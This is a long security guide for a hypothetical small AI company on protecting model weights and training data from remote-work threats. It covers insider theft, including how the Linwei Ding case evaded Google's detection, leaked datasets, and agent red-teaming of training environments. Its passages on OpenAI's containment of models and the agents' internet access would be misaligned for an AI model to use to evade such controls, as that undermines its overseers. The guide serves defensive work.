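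SL2 looks like the natural target for a company of Larkfield's size, but RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. This gap matters a great deal for remote work, because an intruder with Ines's session has all of an insider's permissions. RAND also notes that measures against insiders reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them. It generally advises finishing one level before paying for the next, but I would have Larkfield borrow two measures from SL3, the interface and the second approver, while it is still completing SL2.

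### How well the leading developers protect their weights

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a summary by the Greek news site Protothema. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is right, the two companies can probably withstand ordinary criminals but remain exposed to a capable state.

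Anthropic had already conceded much of this. Gupta writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that the company's August 2026 risk report described its protections as insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against states using advanced methods. Anthropic also said in the report that it was investing in stronger safeguards and that it believed no leading developer had yet reached the necessary level. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the same report, points out that the company's monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Anthropic's admission agrees with the rating from unnamed sources and is better evidence, because it goes against the company's own interest.

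Anthropic told the Financial Times that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter on which industry and government have to work together. OpenAI told the newspaper that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

Outside experts were blunter. Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies, as saying that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3". She recommends isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employees' access, though she accepts that these measures could slow research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories should be required to do much more.

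According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the same story, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of development computers.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from an AI developer did not involve model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where Google trains its models. His job gave him authorised access to confidential material about those data centres.

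*United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the Justice Department's indictment, alleges that Ding uploaded more than 500 files of that material to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Prosecutors said he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network, and that this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The account was with Google's own cloud service, so a rule that allowed uploads based on the provider's name could not have distinguished his uploads from ordinary work.

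According to the indictment, Google registered every device, required two-factor authentication, logged certain file transfers and restricted the most sensitive documents to people who needed them. It also compared where employees used their badges to open doors with where they logged in.

Ding got around the badge check. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) describes surveillance footage showing that another employee scanned Ding's badge at his building while he was in China. A badge reader identifies the badge but not the person holding it. Google's investigators discovered this only because they had another reason to check the camera footage.

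Google noticed some new uploads in December 2023 and questioned Ding, who signed a declaration on 8 December that he had deleted everything. The company did not search his network history until it learned, on about 29 December, that he had spoken at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then found the earlier uploads from 2022, the first of which was 19 months old. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. By those dates, he did so after signing the declaration. When Larkfield catches one improper transfer, it should search everything the account has ever sent before it accepts anyone's word.

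In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department says the evidence covered more than 2,000 pages on Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

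On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the sentence also includes two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, though Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500.

A limit on outgoing traffic would not have stopped him. At a megabyte each, 500 files would take about seven minutes to send under a cap of 10 Mbit/s, the same time as the fine-tuning add-on. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats this kind of know-how as a separate problem, with its own 44 attack routes and five levels.

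### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model

RAND's 2024 report identifies at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. The examples are Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral. Other people already had these models or were about to get them, so the leaks were quite different from an intruder copying a closely guarded checkpoint out of a developer's cloud.

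No theft of that second kind appears to have been publicly confirmed. The ynet article notes that the Financial Times offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models. In 2026, contractors who reached Claude Mythos Preview without permission used an access key to send requests to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights and that Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, though the path had been open for several weeks.

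The lack of public reports is some evidence that criminals haven't stolen a famous model, since they would probably try to sell it or boast about it. It is weaker evidence about states, which would keep the theft quiet and use the model. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### Four defences and what they cost researchers

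RAND's list of priorities begins with keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. RAND said in 2024 that none of the measures on the list was in wide use, though companies could adopt all of them within a year. If Larkfield's jobs save a checkpoint every four hours, a week of training leaves 42 complete copies of the model, and a thief needs only one. Larkfield would lose only the ability to return to earlier checkpoints if it deleted most of them, but an investigator who suspects poisoning may need those old copies. Larkfield could keep one a day in an archive that no everyday account can read.

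RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some said the limits were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Each view may be accurate for some companies. Larkfield moves its weights out of the development environment only when it releases a new version, so it can allow one approved path and block the rest. A developer that constantly sends new models to many data centres and partners would hit its own limits every day.

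OpenAI has a stricter version that keeps internal systems offline by default. That blocks most of the ways to copy weights out, but it also stops Ines from installing a software package or downloading a public dataset. In a company of 40, she would then probably have to run an internal copy of approved packages herself or approve requests one at a time.

**An interface instead of the file.** RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require free access to read them. Ines starts training jobs, sends a model test letters and compares scores, and a service that holds the weights can do all of this without giving her the file. An intruder in her session could still misuse the model but could not copy the weights with a simple download.

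If a developer can submit any training program, an intruder with that developer's access can submit one that copies the weights elsewhere. RAND recommends keeping the code that handles the weights small and simple, with as few outside packages as possible. A second person can then review the code, and the machines that run it don't need internet access.

This is hardest on researchers who study a model's internals, because they work with the weights themselves. They would need an exception or a separate, closely watched machine. Larkfield has no such researchers, so it would lose little beyond the time it takes to build the service.

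**Two-person authorisation** requires a second person to approve any sensitive action. The user requests access to a file, stating the purpose and duration, and the system grants it only after a colleague approves the request from a separate account. An intruder with one stolen session therefore cannot approve their own request. Access ends when the approved time runs out.

How well the rule works depends on which actions it covers. If Larkfield applied it every time someone loaded a model, 30 times a day at three minutes each, approvals would take an hour and a half a day, and within a week people would be approving requests without reading them. If the rule covered only exports, new read permissions on the checkpoint store and changes to sharing settings, there might be two requests a week, and a colleague would have time to think about each. The nightly job needs no approval if it reads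 the weights under its own account and cannot send them outside.

The request will look genuine because it comes from Ines's real account, so the approver should call her rather than send a chat message, which an intruder in her session may be able to answer in her name. Larkfield must also require two people for any change to the approval rule. Otherwise one administrator, or one intruder with an administrator's login, can switch it off.

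RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Larkfield has only 40 staff and contractors, so it would meet the strict standard even if all of them had access. A small company would learn more from counting the people who could get the weights file today without asking anyone.

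**Encryption during computation.** Ordinary encryption of stored files does not stop an attacker using a stolen session, because the storage service decrypts files for any account with permission to read them. It also leaves the weights readable in memory while the chips use them, so anyone who controls the machine can copy them from there. Confidential computing encrypts the weights during computation, using hardware that decrypts them only inside a protected part of the system. The key store releases the key only after checking a signed report from the hardware that identifies the running software.

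This protects the weights from the cloud provider's staff and from an intruder who has taken over the underlying machine. It does not protect them from approved software that writes them out, so the person who approves software becomes as important as the person who holds the key. RAND places this protection at SL4. Its experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, but in mid-2024 they considered it not yet ready for production.

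This arrangement is awkward for researchers. An engineer can no longer log in to a machine to see what a failing job has in memory, and after every software change someone must approve the new version before the key store will release the key. Ines changes her training code most days, while the software behind Larkfield's live service changes perhaps once a month. The company would find it much easier to start with the live service, but an intruder is most likely to steal the sessions of people working in the development environment.

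## Sensitive data disclosure: what leaks from remote work

The intruder in Tomas's account also copied 2,000 claim files, which took less effort than either the poisoning or the model theft. At a megabyte each, including scanned documents, the files would take under three minutes to copy over a 100 Mbit/s home connection. Larkfield can retrain a poisoned model and replace a stolen key, but it can't undo the disclosure of claimants' medical histories.

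Public cases of disclosure are easier to find than public cases of poisoning or stolen weights. In several disclosure cases, an outsider found the data without breaking in, because someone had shared a link too widely or left a database without a password.

### What the environment holds besides the weights

| Material | Where Larkfield keeps it | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Dataset store | Names, addresses and medical details |
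| Training records | Dataset store, notebooks | The same details, plus examples for a rival's model |
| Labelling instructions | Shared documents | The company's rules for a good reply |
| Evaluation answers | Dataset store | The answers to the test the model has to pass |
| Notebook outputs | Notebooks, code repository | Whatever an engineer last displayed |
| Logs | Training cluster, experiment tracker | Failed records, file locations, sometimes passwords |
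| Keys | Key store, and wherever someone pasted one | Entry to other systems |
| Internal chat | An outside messaging service | Plans, and pasted pieces of everything above |

Companies can easily undervalue labelling instructions. Larkfield's might be a 30-page file, smaller than a photograph, that covers when to apologise, how to treat a late claim and which claims go to a human. A rival could give the instructions to its own labellers and get a similar dataset, and a fraudster would learn which claims no human reads.

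If Larkfield's test letters and their expected replies leak to a supplier and come back in next month's training data, the model will score well because it has already seen the answers. Ines would then have no reliable way to tell whether a new version is better or whether someone has sabotaged it.

Notebooks can leak data because they save output in the same file as the code. When Ines displays the first five rows of a dataset, they appear below her code. If she then adds the notebook to the code repository so that a colleague can reuse the code, five claimants' details go with it. Larkfield set the repository's access permissions with only code in mind, so all five contract programmers can read those details.

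### Where the copies collect

Suppose a claimant writes that a burst pipe flooded her kitchen and spoiled the insulin in her fridge. Her letter arrives in the dataset store as a raw file. Ines's script makes a cleaned version, and the letter then enters the fine-tuning set. A labeller opens it in the portal, and his browser may keep a temporary copy. Ines downloads it with 40 others for a test on a train, and her laptop backs them up that night. The model replies oddly to the letter, so she pastes both the letter and the reply into the chat to ask a colleague, and the experiment tracker saves them as a sample output. If she asks a coding assistant to fix the script, the assistant may send the letter to the company that runs its model.

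The letter is now in nine places. Larkfield's permissions on the dataset store cover three of them.

Protection against poisoning makes this worse. If Larkfield saves a new version of the fine-tuning set every working day, the letter will be in about 250 old versions after a year. If the claimant asks the company to delete her data, Ines can't simply edit those versions, because they are locked to prevent tampering. Larkfield could reduce this conflict by replacing names with codes before the data enter the protected store and keeping the list that links codes to people in one small, editable file. Deleting the claimant's line from that list would disconnect her name from every version at once, but the details about the insulin and the burst pipe would remain.

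### Data left open at Microsoft, Scale AI and DeepSeek

Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models in a public GitHub repository, with a storage link for downloading them. The link opened the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the cloud security company Wiz. Wiz found backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. Its researchers told The Stack that they had searched only a small portion of the data and found credentials for Git, Azure, Docker and Slack, among others.

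The link used a shared access signature (SAS), a signed permission included in the web address, so anyone who has the address can use it without logging in. Its creator chooses which files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when it expires. This one covered every file, allowed full control and was valid until 2051. Links of this type are also hard to monitor. Users create them on their own computers, so Azure keeps no list of them, and the storage account looks private to an administrator. To cancel one, the owner has to replace the key that signed it, which also cancels every other link signed with that key.

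The link had been in the repository since 20 July 2020. It was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October someone extended it by 30 years. Wiz found it on 22 June 2023 while scanning the internet for badly configured storage, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later, almost three years after it first appeared. Microsoft (2023) admitted that its own scan of its public repositories had detected the link earlier, but that the finding had been marked as a false alarm.

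Microsoft said that the exposure included no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. It did not explain why the passwords in the backups posed no such risk. They may have been out of date, because both employees had left. Neither company reported whether anyone else had used the link.

The link gave full control, so a stranger could also overwrite files. The account held the models that visitors to the repository were told to download, in a format that can run code when a program loads it. Wiz noted that an attacker could have put hostile code into all of them, so the link put anyone who used the models at risk, as well as Microsoft's data.

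Scale AI, a company that organises data labelling for AI developers, kept documents about client work in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarises a 2025 investigation by Business Insider, whose reporters read thousands of pages in 85 such documents. The documents covered work for Google, Meta and xAI, and included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google. Some were marked confidential, and anyone with the link could edit some of them.

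Anyone who can edit a labelling manual can use it to poison the data. Someone who added one sentence to Larkfield's instructions, telling labellers to recommend a certain repair firm for water damage, would change the work of all ten labellers without logging in to the portal. Comparing two labellers' answers would not expose the change, because both would be following the same false instruction. Larkfield should therefore protect its labelling instructions against changes as carefully as it protects the labels.

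In 2025, DeepSeek left a database open to the internet without a password. Wiz found it within minutes of starting to check the company's public addresses, one of which had "dev" in its name. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of internal systems. Anyone who found it could have taken full control of it. The logs went back to 6 January 2025, but that doesn't show how long the database had been open. DeepSeek closed it promptly when Wiz reported it.

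Outsiders exposed all three problems. Microsoft came closest to finding its own, and its mistake was to dismiss a correct alert.

### The Mercor breach

Intruders also target companies that hold data for many others. In July 2026 an intrusion at Hugging Face exposed internal datasets and credentials. A better-documented breach at Mercor a few months earlier affected several leading AI developers because they used experts Mercor recruits.

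The breach came through the compromised LiteLLM package, which copied credentials from the systems that installed it. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors, states that the intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March 2026 and downloaded personal data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the hostile versions were available for only about 40 minutes. It dates their release to 27 March, which cannot be right if the intruder was already in Mercor's systems on the 24th.

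Lapsus$, the group that claimed the attack, said it had taken about 4 terabytes. According to The Next Web, which cites court filings and the attackers, the claimed data included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reported that Mercor had not confirmed the total. Mercor gave no figure when it announced the end of its investigation in June.

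If the claim is accurate, a cap on outgoing traffic would have helped, but it would not have protected the most important data, the user database. At 10 Mbit/s, copying 4 terabytes would take 37 days, but copying the user database would take only two.

A class action filed on 1 April estimated that the Mercor breach affected more than 40,000 people. Mercor (2026) wrote that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. Both could be true, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported at least seven class actions by 23 April. The plaintiffs allege that the stolen material included facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes the suits' claims and says it has no evidence that the data has been used for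 fraud.

The AI developers worried more that their methods would leak. Mercor's files could show how a developer chooses its data, what it tells its labellers and which skills it is training next. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that TechCrunch saw a sample of the allegedly stolen data, which included material referring to Slack messages and videos that appeared to show Mercor's AI systems talking to its workers. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic made no public comment at first.

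By June, Mercor was describing the effect on customers as very limited and said all the frontier laboratories had increased their work with it over the previous few months. Mercor has an obvious interest in saying so, and it did not explain how this fits with Meta's pause. There is no public evidence that a rival developer has used the methods.

An unauthorised group reportedly used stolen information about Anthropic's naming patterns, a kind of information few companies would classify as confidential, to help find Claude Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release.

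Mercor says the damage was limited partly because many of its customers have Mercor's experts work on the customer's own platform, so Mercor holds less of their data. Larkfield could likewise have its labelling supplier's workers log in to Larkfield's portal, instead of sending the supplier copies of the letters. An intruder at the supplier might still steal a worker's login, but Larkfield could close that login and check its own log to see what the account had opened.

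### Anthropic's internal messages

In early October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, told Anthropic that it had reached the company's internal systems. It was taking part in Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. The Washington Post saw a draft of Cathedral's report, and UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* summarises the newspaper's story. Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to get into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then turned to outside business software that Anthropic used, and their AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. This gave them access to meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models.

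Anthropic confirmed that the testers had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the testers did not reach source code or model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. The business site Inc. Russia adds that Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed the repairs, and that it found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

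The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have something to gain, since Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic was preparing to go public. But they agree on the point that is useful to other companies, which is that the testers came in through ordinary office software.

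A developer that secures its checkpoint store can still leak what its staff say about the checkpoints in chat. Larkfield's chat is probably connected to several outside applications, such as a calendar, a sales tool and a meeting transcriber. Each may be able to read every channel because an employee clicked "allow" two years ago. Larkfield should list these applications, remove those nobody uses and restrict the others to the channels they need.

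### When the model repeats its training data

Training records can leak through the model itself as well as through copied files. Training adjusts a model's weights to make the words in each record more probable, and the model may become able to reproduce repeated or unusual text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Someone who types the opening of a memorised record may get the rest back.

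Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave models 50 tokens from a book, about 38 words, and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce the next 50 tokens at least half the time. The study also found that even the largest models had not memorised most of the books it tested.

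The result doesn't transfer directly to insurance letters, because a famous novel appears online in many copies and quotations, while the letter about the insulin should appear only once in Larkfield's training set. But fine-tuning often passes over the same small set several times, and a letter contains names and numbers that appear nowhere else. If Larkfield's model could repeat one record in a thousand, that would be 100 people's letters.

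Theft makes this worse. Cooper and colleagues could calculate those probabilities because they had the weights. A thief with Larkfield's checkpoint could do the same, while a customer sees only finished replies. The intruder in Tomas's account took 2,000 claim files, but the checkpoint was trained on 100,000 records, so Larkfield should treat the checkpoint's theft as a possible breach of those records too.

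Larkfield can test for memorisation before it releases a model. Ines adds 50 invented letters to the training data, each with a made-up name and claim number, then gives the trained model the opening of each letter. If the model supplies the made-up numbers, it can probably repeat real ones. If it doesn't, the result is only mildly reassuring, because a thief would try many more prompts than Ines.

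Removing duplicates, as her script already does, lowers the risk. Training with differential privacy also lowers it, by limiting how much any one record can change the weights and adding random noise. The noise usually makes the model somewhat worse, so Larkfield would have to check whether the model's replies were still good enough.

### Having less to leak

Data minimisation means keeping only the data a task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. This reduces what an intruder would find, however they got in. The following measures all do this, but all have gaps.

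**No local copies.** Ines works on the data in the cloud notebook, with downloads switched off, and the labellers read letters in the portal, so an infostealer on her laptop finds no sample files. But people can photograph anything they see on a screen. At ten seconds a letter, photographing 2,000 letters would take about five and a half hours instead of three minutes, so the rule makes bulk theft much slower but does very little to protect a single celebrity's claim. Software that takes regular screenshots to catch this creates a new store of confidential pictures, like the one the plaintiffs say Mercor lost. Engineers also get around the rule when the connection is bad, so Ines needs a file of invented letters to use on the train.

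**Masked or synthetic data.** Masking replaces identifying details in real records. Ines's script blanks out policy numbers, but names appear in the body of the letters, where a program has to recognise them. If it catches 99% of the names in 100,000 letters with one name each, 1,000 remain. A letter can also identify someone without naming them, since only one household in a village may have had a burst pipe and spoiled insulin.

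Synthetic records are invented to resemble real ones and are good enough for testing code, so most engineers could use them most of the time. But if a model trained on real letters writes the synthetic ones, it may repeat parts of the originals. Synthetic letters also tend to be tidier than real ones, so a model trained only on them might handle a rambling, angry letter badly. Larkfield could give programmers synthetic letters and let only the training job read the real ones.

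**Key scanning.** A scanner searches code, notebooks and messages for text that looks like a password or key, ideally before the code reaches the repository. It recognises keys with a distinctive format far more reliably than ordinary passwords, and it may miss a key in a screenshot. In the Microsoft case, the scanner correctly raised an alert, but nobody acted on it. Microsoft has since extended its checks to links that grant too much access or last too long. Larkfield could adopt a simpler rule that nobody may close an alert as false until they have cancelled the key or shown that it doesn't work.

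**Expiring links.** Microsoft recommends that storage links last an hour or less. Wiz suggests using links tied to a user's identity, which Azure limits to seven days, and a separate storage account for anything a company shares with outsiders. An expiry date doesn't help if someone can extend it, as happened at Microsoft in 2021, and it has no effect on files already downloaded. Even an hour is long enough to copy Larkfield's whole model between cloud accounts, which takes 13 minutes. A link's scope therefore matters more than its duration. A separate account would have kept the workstation backups out of reach even with a link valid until 2051.

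**Clearing notebook outputs.** A small program can remove the outputs from every notebook when someone commits it to the code repository. The outputs may remain in the notebook server's automatic copies, and they will remain in any report Ines exported. Git also keeps outputs from before Larkfield installed the program, so somebody has to search the history once. Colleagues will complain, because they open old notebooks to look at the charts. As a compromise, Ines can display counts and averages instead of rows.

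Deleting old data is the least technical measure, and companies neglect it because it is rarely anyone's job. Microsoft lost control of two workstation backups whose owners no longer worked there. Larkfield probably has similar data, such as claim files from an insurer that ended its contract, or the home folder of a contractor who left in spring. Each folder needs a named owner and a date by which that person must justify keeping it.

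## Setting up remote access: the controls in order

Larkfield can delete its old claim files, but Ines still has to reach the current ones from home every morning. Her virtual private network (VPN) and phone code satisfy the first measure in HRS-04, the Cloud Security Alliance's control on remote working. They defend well against a stranger who has bought or guessed a password, but much less well against the six routes that intruders use.

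| Route | What the VPN and phone code do | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised laptop | Little, because the intruder uses the laptop's own tunnel or copies the session token | Company-managed devices, sessions tied to one device |
| Key left in code | Nothing, if the cloud accepts the key from any address | Credentials that expire within an hour, storage that refuses outside connections |
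| Service open to the internet | Nothing, because visitors don't pass through the tunnel | No public addresses, a login on every service |
| Malicious package | Nothing, because the package runs inside the tunnel | Approved packages, narrow permissions for each job |
| Contractor or supplier | Keep out strangers, but not a contractor's colleagues or a leaver | One account per person, with an end date |
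| False identity | Nothing, because the company gives the impostor both | Identity checks, limited permissions for new people |

The other HRS-04 measures help more, especially those on devices, local copies and role-based access, but a company could follow all of them and still leave three routes open to attackers. The measures require strong authentication from remote developers but don't mention scripts, so the key for the nightly job could stay in the code. They recommend a "secure" cloud environment without ruling out a notebook with a public address. An impostor could comply with every measure, including the regular training. The Alliance deals with that risk under HRS-01, its control on background checks.

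### Step 1: List everyone and everything that connects

Larkfield can build its list in a day from the accounts in the login service, the keys and job accounts in the cloud, the storage log for the past three months, and its payroll and supplier invoices. The mismatches between these records matter most. An account with no matching person on the payroll probably belongs to someone like Tomas. A key that appears in the storage log but has no known owner may be in use by a forgotten script or an intruder.

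Each entry needs to state its owner, its purpose, what it reads and writes, how it logs in and when its access ends. The Alliance recommends an up-to-date register of staff authorised to use AI workloads, as part of its control on employment agreements. A staff register alone would omit the nightly script, the labelling platform and Ines's coding assistant.

A company can do this by hand or use a scanner. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI has its models search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that one of the company's AI products found 13 weaknesses in his personal website in about 15 minutes and dealt with them in another hour. A personal website is far simpler than a training environment, and Brockman was recommending something his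 company sells. OpenAI's advice to begin with read-only scans is still sensible. Larkfield should let a scanner read its settings but not its files, because an intruder who took over the scanner could open anything the scanner could.

The list will also show which access nobody uses. Deleting it at once could break a job that runs only at the end of each quarter, so Larkfield should write down the current setting, switch the access off and restore it if something fails.

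### Step 2: Choose the devices

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Company-managed laptop | The company installs updates, blocks unknown programs and can lock a lost machine | Costs money, and contractors may have to carry two laptops |
| Personal computer | Costs nothing, and people can start the same day | The company can't tell whether the machine is up to date or who else uses it |
| Remote desktop | Files stay on a cloud machine, and the user sees only a picture of its screen | Slow on a poor connection, and useless without one |

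The LastPass breach is a strong argument against letting anyone with wide access work on a personal computer, since the intruder reached the senior engineer's vault through a media program on a home machine. A remote desktop would have solved part of that problem by keeping claim files and cloud keys in the cloud, where an infostealer on the home machine would not find them. But a keylogger would still record the password, and an intruder who controlled the machine could wait for the owner to log in and then use the open session.

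Larkfield can slow the removal of data through a remote desktop by switching off file transfer and the shared clipboard. These settings don't slow an intruder who wants to change data, because editing one line of the cleaning script is enough to poison the fine-tuning set. Remote desktops therefore help much more against theft and disclosure than against poisoning.

The 25 staff and five contract programmers should have managed laptops. The ten labellers can keep their own computers if the portal shows one letter at a time and offers no download. For a programmer on a three-week contract, a remote desktop is cheaper and quicker than posting a laptop. The clipboard rule will probably cause the most complaints, because programmers often paste error messages into search engines. Larkfield could let them copy and paste short pieces of text but not files.

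### Step 3: Make the login hard to steal

An attacker can steal a six-digit code with a fake login page and use it before it expires. If Ines enters her password and code on a copy of Larkfield's login page, a program can pass both to the real page within seconds.

A phishing-resistant key prevents this because Ines has no code to give away. The key can be a small USB device or a chip in a phone or laptop. When Ines registers it, the key creates a private number that never leaves it and a matching public number that the login service stores. At each login, the service sends a new random challenge. Her browser adds the address of the page she is on, and the key signs both with the private number. If the page is fake, the signed address is wrong and the real service rejects the login.

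The key doesn't prevent device code phishing, in which the victim approves the attacker's login on the genuine page. Larkfield should switch off device code login for everyone who doesn't need it. The key also doesn't protect the session token that Ines's browser receives after she logs in.

In a device-bound session, the laptop keeps another private number in a protected chip, and the service accepts the session token only with a fresh proof from that chip. An infostealer can copy the token, but the copy won't work on another machine. An intruder who controls Ines's laptop can still use the session there, so Larkfield also needs managed devices.

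Some companies shorten their sessions instead. Suppose an infostealer copies an ordinary token at a random moment in a 12-hour session. The thief has six hours left on average, and copying Larkfield's whole model between cloud accounts takes 13 minutes. If sessions last an hour, the thief has 30 minutes on average, which is still long enough. Short sessions do help against an old token, like the one the intruder found on Tomas's laptop. They also make Ines log in eight times a day instead of once, which takes her about four more minutes.

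Larkfield should therefore bind sessions to devices wherever its services allow it, and keep the 12-hour limit for those sessions. Some command-line tools store an ordinary token in a file. For those tools, Larkfield should cut sessions to one hour on any system that holds weights or claim files.

This argument is based on how the mechanisms work, not on a count of break-ins they have prevented. The LastPass breach is one practical example that supports it. The intruder got past the second factor with a stolen cookie that marked the device as trusted, and could not have used a copy elsewhere if the cookie had worked only on the engineer's computer.

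People lose keys, so the recovery process needs the same care as the login. If the help desk gives a new login to anyone who phones and sounds upset, an attacker could get one by posing as an employee. Larkfield can issue two keys per person and have a manager confirm any replacement on a video call. At an assumed $30 each, 80 keys would cost $2,400.

### Step 4: Choose the network path

A VPN connects the laptop to the company's network. It works with almost any tool, and Larkfield already has one. But it often checks the user only at the start, and then lets the laptop reach whatever the network allows.

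A gateway in front of every service checks who is making each request, whether their device is healthy and whether they may use that service. An intruder on a labeller's computer could reach only the labelling portal. The company has to configure each service separately, though, and tools that don't run in a browser can be awkward to connect.

A browser-only workspace runs the editor, notebook and terminal in the cloud. Larkfield wouldn't have to install anything on the laptop, which suits short contracts. But security would depend heavily on the browser, and a malicious extension may be able to read the pages that Ines opens.

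None of these controls protects cloud storage unless the storage itself refuses connections that bypass them. A dataset store usually has its own internet address, so an intruder with a valid key can reach it without using the VPN. In 2024, OpenAI described how it dealt with this: researchers connected through a VPN, private links joined the storage that held model weights to the research environment, and the network blocked outgoing traffic except to a list of approved destinations. The private links also kept that list short, because fewer services needed a route over the internet.

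Larkfield can keep its VPN for the programmers if it limits them to the notebook service, the code repository and the page for submitting jobs. The labellers need only the portal, so they should reach it through a gateway and have no VPN account.

Whichever path it chooses, Larkfield will keep a few connections that people don't usually think of as remote access, such as the login service and the log collector. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, is mainly about containing AI models, but one finding also matters for staff access. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut the connections that models might use to reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI then had AI agents attack the environment,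 and in almost every one of these services they found vulnerabilities that gave them limited internet access.

Larkfield worries mostly about people getting in, rather than agents like these trying to get out. But an intruder already inside could use the same faults to send data out. Larkfield should update its login and logging services first, and let each connect only to the addresses it needs.

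### Step 5: Take notebooks and clusters off the public internet

Garcia writes in *Security Tips For Your AI Cloud Infrastructure* that cloud AI services are generally open to the internet by default, and that some run on the provider's default network, which typically has weak firewall rules. Garcia works for NCC Group, a consultancy that tests such systems for clients. The advice is undated and providers change their defaults, so Larkfield should check its own settings.

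The company can scan for public addresses and close them, or it can set a rule in the cloud account that blocks their creation. The rule is better because a scan finds an address only after it is public. But the rule will also block Ines when she wants to give a customer a demonstration. She could use a separate cloud account for that, with invented letters and no connection to the real data stores.

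Larkfield also needs a notebook template, a set of standard settings for every new notebook. Garcia recommends hardened templates for notebooks and training machines. For Google's cloud, Garcia suggests starting with Google's extended security policy for AI, which enforces a set of protective settings. Larkfield's template could give each notebook a private address, require a login, withhold administrator rights and shut the notebook down after two idle hours. The shutdown will annoy people because it clears the notebook's memory, and Ines may need five minutes to reload her data.

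Even well-chosen settings drift over time. OpenAI keeps the expected configuration of its research infrastructure as code, and an automated system enforces it, usually several times a day. At Larkfield, a similar system would close a notebook within hours of an engineer opening it from a hotel, even if the engineer forgot about it.

Sharing a notebook can also grant access. Someone who can edit Ines's notebook can add a line of code that runs with her permissions the next time she runs it. Colleagues who only want to see her results should have view-only permission.

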